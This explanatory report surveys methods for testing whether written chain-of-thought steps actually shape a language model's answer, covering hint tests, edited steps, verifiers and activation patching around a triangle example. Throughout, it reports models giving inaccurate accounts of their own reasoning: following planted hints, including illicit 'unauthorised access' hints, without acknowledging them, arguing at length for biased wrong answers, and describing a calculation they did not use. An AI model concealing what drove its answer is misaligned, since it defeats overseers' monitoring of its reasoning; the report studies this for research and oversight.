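# Testing whether stated reasoning steps influence a language model's answer: text edits, verifier models and activation patching

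## What does it mean for a written step to influence an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a hard question, most current models write out some reasoning, often many lines, before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought and usually count each sentence or line as one step. The chain reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people use it that way. Programmers check it for mistakes, doctors may use it to judge a suggested diagnosis, and AI developers run automatic monitors over it to catch a model that is about to do something harmful.

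That use assumes that the written steps help produce the answer. Some do, but others play no part in it because the answer comes from computation elsewhere in the model, and a reader can't tell which is which from the text alone. Researchers test for the difference by editing the question or the written text to see whether the answer changes, training a second model to judge the reasoning, or overwriting numbers inside the original model while it runs.

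The running example is a school problem from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a July 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, which asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain applies the Pythagorean theorem, states that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, adds the three sides and ends with 30 cm. Suppose a tester changes the written 13 to 14 and lets the model continue. A model that uses the step adds 5, 12 and 14 and answers 31, while one that bypasses it answers 30 because it has obtained the hypotenuse, or the whole perimeter, some other way.

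### From question to answer, one token at a time

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the chain and the answer. When the model is about to write "30", its input contains the question and every line of the chain, so the answer can depend on either.

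The answer can also depend on computation that never appears as text. Nearly all leading models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer in turn reads and adds to. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions. Activity at a later position never causes activity at an earlier one, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage to their parts, explains. A model could therefore work out the 13 in its middle layers at the last word of the question, before writing anything, and attention could carry that value straight to the answer.

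A transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. Within one run, information moves up the layers and forward through the text. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token, which the first layer receives on the next run. A calculation with more successive stages than the network has layers must therefore pass through the text at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. It adds that other relevant reasoning may still stay out of the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and the triangle is surely easy enough for that.

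Language models can do a growing range of tasks without a chain of thought. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares two OpenAI models, with the chain of thought switched off, on questions that require several facts in sequence. On a selection of problems where GPT-5.6 Sol does badly throughout, the newer GPT-6 Astra does well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says such advances already cast doubt on the future of monitoring chains, though its own experiments suggest that training can make chains more informative. Test results can therefore become outdated, because a newer model may not need a step that an older one needed.

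Researchers disagree about where most of the reasoning happens. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out the competing views. If reasoning runs mainly through hidden states, as the title claims, then changing those states should alter the reasoning even where the text is partial or missing. If it runs mainly through the written text, edits to the text should have the strongest effect. A third view is that the benefit comes from extra computing time, whatever the text contains. In support of this view, Barez and colleagues cite Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who found that models could solve some problems they had previously failed when given meaningless filler tokens such as "..." to compute over. A chain can therefore help regardless of its content. A *load-bearing step* is a written step whose content matters, so that changing the content changes later steps or the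 final answer. The term excludes steps that help only by adding computing time.

### A causal graph with two routes

A graph of three nodes captures most of these possibilities. An arrow means that changing one thing can change the next.

```
question ─────► chain of thought ─────► answer
    │                                     ▲
    └─────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The long lower arrow stands for every route from question to answer that skips the written content, including hidden computation. A model need not use both routes on every task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested which arrows were active in GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. They corrupted the chain while keeping the instruction constant, then separately added a wrong suggested answer to the instruction while keeping the chain constant. On school maths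 problems, the corrupted chain cut accuracy from 74% to 2% and the wrong suggestion changed almost nothing, so the model was using the upper route. On long addition, the corrupted chain lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the suggestion lowered it to 23%. Here the instruction was a common cause of the chain and the answer, with no detectable arrow between them. Bao and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model writes the chain to fit an answer already present in its internal state. On multiplication, both arrows were active.

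To measure the strength of each route, *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) borrows from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Suppose a second question is about a triangle with legs of 6 and 8, a hypotenuse of 10 and a perimeter of 24. Let Y be the model's answer, where the first subscript marks the question and the second marks the chain, with 0 for the original and 1 for the replacement. Y₀₀, the answer to the original question with its own chain, is 30.

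| Effect | Definition | What the model gets | A model that relies on the chain | A model that bypasses the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y₀₀ − Y₁₁ | New question, new chain | 30 − 24 = 6 | 30 − 24 = 6 |
| Direct | Y₀₀ − Y₁₀ | New question, old chain | 30 − 30 = 0 | 30 − 24 = 6 |
| Indirect | Y₀₀ − Y₀₁ | Old question, new chain | 30 − 24 = 6 | 30 − 30 = 0 |

In practice, researchers average over many questions and compare accuracy. On school maths problems, Paul and colleagues found an indirect effect of 56 percentage points and a direct effect of 1 for the version of ChatGPT available at the time. For GPT-4, the indirect effect was 21 points and the direct effect was 30. Both models are now outdated, but the results show how much two models can differ in how they rely on the chain for the same problems.

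Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. A model with redundancy, meaning several routes to the same answer, might give 30 whenever either the question or the chain supports it. Both effects are then zero, although the total effect is 6.

This distinction also applies to single steps. Changing 13 to 14 can affect the answer directly or through the later line that adds up the sides. If a tester makes the change but leaves that line as "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", the edit can't affect the answer through it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the step had no influence. Letting the model rewrite everything after the edit captures the step's total effect. Research on network internals uses the same terms for a network's components. *The Hydra Effect*, for example, defines a component's direct effect as the effect that reaches the output without passing through other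 components.

### Correct, plausible, load-bearing, faithful

Readers easily confuse a step's correctness, its plausibility and its influence on the answer. For a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the step "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" is correct because 25 + 144 = 169, and it would still be correct if it had no effect on the answer. A step is plausible if a reader would accept it, even if it is false. For example, a hurried reader might accept "The hypotenuse is √169 = 14 cm".

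The step influences the answer if changing 13 to 14 changes the answer to 31. A false step can also influence the answer, as it would if the model wrote 14 by mistake and then used it in the sum. A written step can also go unused. Barez and colleagues describe chains, documented by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which a model gives the hypotenuse as 16 but then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the sum without noting the change.

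Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer. The 13 belongs to a faithful account if the model got 30 by adding 13 to the legs and nothing omitted from the chain determined the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an unfaithful case. The prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies it as its last step and answers 32 without mentioning where the number came from. Editing the 32 in that step could change the answer, so the step may well influence it. The chain is still unfaithful, because it presents the copied number as the result of the model's own addition.

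In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide faithfulness into four criteria. *Causal relevance* requires each step to make a difference to the answer. If a tester can replace an assertion with its negation and get the same answer, the assertion was irrelevant. *Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning, so the copied 32 fails this criterion. *Completeness* requires the chain to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, though it need not match the internal computation item by item. *Soundness* requires the reasoning to meet the normal standards of its field, such as logic or law.

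Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three criteria. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary, yet they concede that a model can reason badly, in which case an accurate account would have to include the bad reasoning. A test of influence can ignore soundness, since a wrong step may affect the answer as much as a right one.

Tests of influence cannot show whether a written chain of reasoning is complete. Barez and colleagues call a chain causal when its steps measurably affect what follows, and they stress that a causal chain can still be incomplete. They cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, features resembling a lookup table (roughly, "add something near 36 to something near 60") operated alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the sum, the model described carrying digits in the ordinary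 way and did not mention the lookup. Similarly, in the triangle example, a written 13 and a memorised fact about 5-12-13 triangles may both push the answer towards 30, and a test that shows the first influence does not show whether the second exists.

How much the gap matters depends on how the chain is used. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain can be a valuable safety layer even if it doesn't represent all of the reasoning. A monitor may need only one incriminating line. Barez and colleagues accept the use of chains for monitoring but object to presenting them as explanations. They count 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought that build a method or a safety argument that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. The 2025 version of their paper instead counted 244 papers that treat chains as a means of interpreting models. They call such reliance "load-bearing", but in a different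 sense from the one used for a load-bearing step.

### Three kinds of test and the access they need

The 2025 version proposed three ways to check whether a reasoning chain causally influences the model's answer. In the black-box approach, a tester omits or paraphrases a step and checks whether the model still reaches the same answer. The known risk is that the answer may change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

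The grey-box approach trains a separate verifier on pairs of chains for the same prompt. In each pair, the model used one chain to produce its answer, while the other looks plausible but did not cause the answer. Researchers create the second chain by deleting or altering critical steps, or by generating a distracting explanation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge assuming that such changes reduce or remove causal influence. That is a large assumption, because if the model bypasses its chain, the original chain had no influence on the answer either.

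Their white-box approach looks for the internal activations tied to each step, swaps or removes them, and measures what happens to the answer.

The 2026 version no longer uses this division. It puts text edits under "measurement", along with tests that plant a hint in the prompt. A second heading covers tests on activations and now includes the verifier, as a less demanding substitute for experiments that are impractical to run on every chain. A third covers norms for reporting. The 2025 version defined a chain as causal if modifying or removing its steps would change the output. The 2026 version instead requires the steps to have corresponding activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, so a text edit alone cannot establish that a chain is causal.

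The older labels are still useful, but papers define them differently. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) calls a method "gray-box" if it applies simple probes, which are small classifiers, to a model's activations, whereas Barez and colleagues used the word for trained verifiers. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers also predict whether a step is correct rather than whether it influenced the answer, so they would pass a correct 13 that played no part in the answer. On synthetic arithmetic, their white-box method reached an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.76 for the best rival. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong step above a random correct one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

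From here on, this report uses the labels from the 2025 division. A grey-box test uses a trained scorer to evaluate reasoning chains without intervening. A probe counts as grey-box only when it is used this way, and it then needs more access to the model than a verifier that reads text.

| Kind of test | What it does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Changes the question or the written text and observes only the output | Prompts and answers; for edits to a step, also the visible chain and a way to make the model continue from altered text |
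| Grey-box | Has a separately trained model or classifier score the chain, without intervening on the model under test | The chain and labelled examples for training; for some verifiers, also probabilities or activations from the original run |
| White-box | Reads internal states or weights, usually in order to change them | The weights, or an interface that exposes internal states |

These requirements determine who can run which tests. If a company hides the model's chain of thought from users, outsiders can only vary the question. White-box work also needs its own data. Zhao and colleagues had to generate and label new chains because existing collections of labelled reasoning contain text but no record of the model's internal states.

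Results can be hard to interpret even with full access to the model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced internal states at the positions of the chain's tokens and compared the damage with that from replacing states at random other positions. In one model, Qwen3-4B, replacing the chain's states did no extra damage at any layer. The model may have bypassed its chain, but they warn that attention in an earlier layer may instead have already copied the 13 to a position outside the chain, in which case replacing states at the chain's positions would come too late to affect the answer.

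## What does changing the question reveal?

Someone who can see only a model's prompts and replies can still test its reasoning by asking the same question twice with one thing changed. The usual version is the hint test. For example, the tester turns the triangle problem into a multiple-choice question, with 30 cm as option (A) and 32 cm as option (B), and asks it without a hint. The model answers (A). The tester then asks again in a fresh conversation, adding the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model now answers (B), the tester checks whether the chain of thought includes the professor's opinion as a reason.

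Over many questions this yields a mention rate, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines as a fraction:

> mention rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option, with a chain that credits the hint) ÷ (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

The count excludes questions where the model ignored the hint or had already chosen the hinted option, because a single pair of answers shows no effect on those questions.

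### From reordered options to planted answers

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman. In one design they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter, and in another they suggested an answer outright. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option that fit the pattern, but that their chains of thought never mentioned the reordering. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Across the study's tasks, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

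In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. Some looked innocent, such as a professor's opinion or an answer embedded in the question's metadata, while others were plainly improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each chain referred to the hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the mention rate stayed below 2% when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more.

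### What counts as mentioning the hint?

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a very different mention rate for DeepSeek-R1. They measured 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such reasoning training. But they used different hints and a different judge, so the discrepancy may not be due to the model.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning chains to isolate the judge's effect. The chains came from 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and covered cases where a hint had changed the answer. The first classifier searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second had three language models vote on every chain without such a phrase. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the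 answer.

| Kind of hint | Phrase search | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Question metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is widest for opinions, where search plus vote accepted 883 chains that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted two that search plus vote rejected. A chain containing "the professor suggests (B), but let me work it out" passes a phrase search whether or not the opinion decided the answer. The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first under search plus vote and seventh under Claude. Young does not claim that any of the three classifiers is correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored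 94.8% with one classifier and 74.8% with another, so Chen and colleagues' 39% can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

Smaller choices also affect the measured rate. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instructs its judge to answer "not verbalised" when in doubt, which lowers the rate by design. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of the answer text that followed, so a tester who sees only the answer text would get a far lower figure.

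### Newer models and hints that arrive through a tool

According to the LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic has said in reports on its recent models that the hint test no longer works because the models no longer use the hints. Later results suggest that models do still use them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on science questions that each model got right at least half the time. All eleven chose a wrong option more often when the question's metadata named it as the answer. Since a model may also switch by chance, Dhoot and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it chose that option without a hint. Counting only cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint, the remaining effect ranged from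 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

Dhoot and colleagues then disguised the hint as a calculation. In one hint, A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and the option number is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. Since 23 + 3 = 26, the remainder is 2, which points to option C. The rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell close to chance for most models, and to 5 points above chance for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always showed the working. These results extend a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues, obtained only on Google's Gemini models, and fit the argument that models have to use the written text to carry out sufficiently long calculations. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that a model may be less inclined to act on a hint it has to spell out.

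In all these tests the hint is in the prompt. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, also read emails, files and stored notes, and any of these can sway an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 prompts, to test this. The questions have no single right answer; one concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hint reveals the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. The testers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that they wrote into the conversation beforehand.

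Gema and colleagues also require the chain to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of their chains state that decision, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all answers follow the preference without a stated decision in the chain.

On all 15 open-weight models tested, chains stated the decision less often when the hint came through the tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, though OLMo seldom followed tool hints. The share of all hinted questions on which models followed the hint without declaring it was 3 to 21 points higher for tool hints. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this second gap on seven models and widened it on four.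 On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed hints in the user's message without declaring it.

FACE-Eval is weaker than the ordinary hint test in one respect. It uses only questions on which the model took no firm side without the hint, but each question has just two sides, so some answers will match the user's side by chance. Its figures are therefore stronger evidence that answers agree with the hint than that the hint influenced them.

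### What a moved answer proves

In the original test, the two prompts differ only in the hint, so if the model answers (B) more often with the hint than without it, the hint caused the difference. In that case, a chain that doesn't mention the hint omits something that affected the answer.

However, the test misses a good deal of influence. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models each question 200 to 500 times, with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the hinted option. On average, a hint from a given source raised the log-odds by about the same amount for any starting p between 10% and 90%, and it left the ratios among the other options nearly unchanged. A shift of 1.5, for example, takes an option from 40% to 75%, but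 from 10% to only 33%. The hint is equally strong in both cases, but a tester who asks once with the hint and once without is more likely to detect its influence in the first. The answers that change in a hint test therefore come disproportionately from questions on which the model was already uncertain. A professor's opinion moved answers most, but "my dog thinks" moved them about as much as "my friend thinks".

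The hint test does not show whether any written step influenced the answer. Suppose the triangle chain works out the hypotenuse as 13, adds the sides wrongly and ends at 32 without mentioning the professor. The tester knows that the professor's opinion influenced the answer, but not whether the written 13 did, because nobody has changed it. The same is true when a chain mentions the hint. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the calculation behind a hint even when they could do it without writing anything, so written working does not show that the model needed to write it.

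There is some evidence that a hint makes the written steps matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 questions with and without a hint. The chains had about as many steps either way, but far fewer steps were consequential with the hint, even when the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The paper calls for more investigation before any firm conclusion.

### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

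Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain shouldn't be called unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A transformer computes along many paths at once, and any account of that computation in sentences has to compress it and leave parts out. In their view, a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete.

They first reproduced the usual result. On three small models and three sets of questions, when a hint changed the model's answer, about 80% or more of the reasoning chains didn't credit the hint. They then ran other tests on those chains. One test replaces the whole chain with "..." and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, with black squares marking the suggested answer, it changed in 58 of 95 cases on one question set. For Llama-3.3-70B, with the answer in the metadata, it changed in 1 of 471. Another test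 trains the model to forget a single step. On one question set with a professor's hint, this changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in 32 of the 34 cases where the test applied. Many of the chains that didn't credit the hint therefore did contain material that affected the answer, though how many depends heavily on the model and the hint.

Their next argument concerns repeated sampling. If a chain leaves out the hint for want of space, another attempt might include it. They drew 128 chains per question and kept the n whose answer moved to the hinted option, of which c credited the hint. The chance that at least one of k chains drawn from these credits it is

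> faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over questions. With a professor's hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, the curves for all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast as a sign that the omissions under the professor's hint are largely incompleteness.

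The faithful@k measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If 10 chains in 100 acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, although the chains are the same. A flat curve may mean only that acknowledgments are very rare under that hint. Zaman and Srivastava concede that for a single question the measure cannot distinguish a model that always uses the hint and sometimes reports it from one whose chains are only occasionally faithful. They also varied the number of chains but not the length of each. Chen and colleagues had found that chains omitting the hint tended to be longer than those acknowledging it, which is evidence against lack of space as the main cause. Also, someone monitoring a deployed model usually has only one chain to read.

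Their mediation analysis is the stronger part of the case. Using only chains that never mention the hint, it splits the hint's effect into direct and indirect parts, as Paul and colleagues did for the effect of a new question. Suppose the model gives option (B) a probability of 5% when it sees the question without the hint and the chain it wrote for that question. Adding the hint while keeping that chain raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but supplying the chain the model wrote with the hint raises the probability from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

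In the experiment with the professor's hint, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for gemma-3-4b. Metadata hints had a mainly direct effect. On Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning chains written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

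These results count against the idea that a chain which leaves out a hint has no effect on the answer. They do not show that the chain is an honest account of how the model reached that answer. A model may build a false argument for (B) because the professor favoured (B), then answer (B) because of the argument. The steps would then affect the answer, but a reader could not learn from them why the model started arguing for (B). Some of the effect may also be copying, since some chains state the answer before the model gives it.

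Errors by the model they used to detect mentions weaken their own count of omissions. The model found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found in a sample of 100 chains, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. When they repeated the first two tests on chains without any wording from the hint, the overall pattern held.

Barez and colleagues respond in one sentence to the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, saying that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. They don't discuss the experiments. Much of the dispute is about definitions, because their criteria for faithfulness include completeness, and a hint that reversed the answer is surely a critical cause. By these criteria, Zaman and Srivastava's "incomplete" chains are unfaithful too. Barez and colleagues do accept that a high mention rate does not show that the remaining steps had any effect.

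A single study can also test both whether a model mentions a hint and whether the hint influences its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, then changed the hint's value either in the prompt or where it appeared in the reasoning chain. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods made models mention the hints more often and made their answers depend more on the value written in the chain.

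## What happens when a written step is changed or removed?

To test whether the written 13 in the triangle problem influences the answer, a tester has to change or remove it. Many later studies reuse four edits from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In that paper, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, now long out of date, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The researchers edited this reasoning before asking, in a new message, for "the single, most likely answer".

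| Edit | What the tester does | If the result changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the chain after a given sentence and asks for the answer | The missing sentences affected the answer | The model had enough to reach its answer by then |
| Inserted mistake | Replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model write the rest | The wrong sentence affected the answer | The model ignored the mistake or recovered from it |
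| Paraphrase | Has another model reword the start of the chain, then lets the model write the rest | If accuracy falls, the exact wording mattered | The wording probably carried no hidden information |
| Filler | Replaces the chain with a row of "..." | If accuracy rises above the no-chain level, extra computing time helps by itself | Extra computing time alone does not explain the benefit |

### Results by task and model size

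For each cut, Lanham and colleagues recorded the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. They plotted this share against the fraction of the chain kept and measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if cutting never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, 0.26 on the logic puzzles of LogiQA, and only 0.02 on easy science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

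The chain could influence answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point but influenced answers more than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, it lowered accuracy by almost five points but still influenced more answers than it did on several tasks where it helped.

Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it could not have introduced a better answer. Filler text did not raise accuracy either, though Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found problems on which it does. Zaman and Srivastava used a single "..." in their filler test because repeated dots give less reliable measurements.

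To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less computation: the share of answers that stay the same with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. When the task was to add 2 to 16 numbers, answers depended less on the chain as models got larger and the sums got easier, since a model that can already do the sum has less need of the written steps.

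### The line that gives the answer away

Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginnings of reasoning chains because the last sentences usually state the answer. This precaution matters for other edits too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, in models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the steps were corrupted but the last line gave the correct answer, the models were right 95% and 99% of the time. Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 56 to 94.

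Damage to the end of the chain mattered most when the chain closed with an explicit answer; otherwise, damage to the beginning mattered most. So a tester who changes 13 to 14 but leaves "The perimeter is 30 cm" at the bottom may be testing little more than whether the model copies the last line. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) includes suitable controls: keeping only the last line, removing only that line, and supplying an unrelated chain.

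### Change a step, cut the chain and let the model continue

Another solution is to discard everything after the edited step, as Jia and Mu (2026) do in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and made the model continue from there. On school maths problems they changed a number or an operator. On other questions they used five kinds of text edit, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or negating a fact. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the same operation for AI agents as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), which sets step k to a new value and regenerates all later steps.

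Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model write the rest, but they then asked for the answer in a new message. Jia and Mu avoided the new message because it can lead the model to solve the question again.

In the triangle problem, the altered text might read "5² + 12² = 169, so the hypotenuse is 14 cm". The model can continue in three ways:

- **Silent bypass.** It writes "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm" and makes no comment on the 14.
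- **Self-correction.** It writes "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13, not 14" and goes on to 30.
- **Error propagation.** It writes "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 14 = 31 cm".

Jia and Mu sorted 21,238 Gemma continuations this way and repeated the experiment on two other small models. The table shows the share of continuations they labelled as error propagation, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the same questions in brackets. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU contains exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

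| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tasks where the model is weaker. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has four options and gets the same kinds of edits. The rate at which errors spread for Gemma ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Jia and Mu consider the pattern within MMLU their cleanest evidence.

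The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, does not fit the pattern. Jia and Mu suggest that such training encourages a model to check itself. But the edited steps came from the text the model writes after its long reasoning section. If that section remained in the input, the model may have been able to copy the right answer from it.

### Is it the task or the edit?

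Gemma's three rates could differ because of the dataset's difficulty or the type of edit, since GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical edits. To separate these causes, Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. Text edits on GSM8K spread in 6.5% of cases, close to the 3.9% for numerical edits. Numerical edits on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, spread in 64.5% of cases.

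| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, the type of edit for 0.8%, and their interaction for the rest. The experiment shows that the weakness of numerical edits can't explain the low rate on GSM8K. The 98.8% is harder to accept as a general result, because "difficulty" here is a ranking of four groups of tasks, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty too. Multistep arithmetic ranks highest, although text edits spread less there than on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. The type of edit also made a difference of 46 percentage points within that task, where a wrong number does the most damage because the task consists of calculating with it.

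The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, as the rates at which errors spread after adding 1 to a number and after doubling it were within four percentage points of each other. Position mattered more. The rate fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones, partly because a late error has fewer steps left in which to spread.

### Where bypass ends and correction begins

Keyword rules could not label every continuation, so Jia and Mu had Claude Haiku judge the unclear ones. They then re-judged the 15,336 continuations that did not propagate the error, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the versions. A figure such as Gemma's 36.3% self-correction on MMLU therefore means little without the judge's exact prompt.

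Two people labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels, and they agreed with each other on every case of error propagation. They matched the original labels 96.2% of the time on whether the error propagated, but only 76.0% of the time when they also had to separate bypass from correction. Most of those mismatches were continuations originally labelled as corrections that both people labelled as silent bypass.

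In a random part of the sample, human labellers also found error propagation in only 24% of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. The scoring script had marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The human figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks is unchanged but the gap is smaller.

Probes trained on Gemma's hidden states identified error propagation with 86.2% accuracy and silent bypass with 79.4%. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream never changed bypass or error propagation into another outcome. A stronger intervention that used eight directions changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 error-propagation cases.

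### Does a surviving answer mean the step went unused?

Jia and Mu write that if the model recovers the right answer, the written chain did not causally determine the output. This is reasonable for the edited step, since the answer was 30 whether the step contained 13 or 14. But the model may still have used the 13 in its original run.

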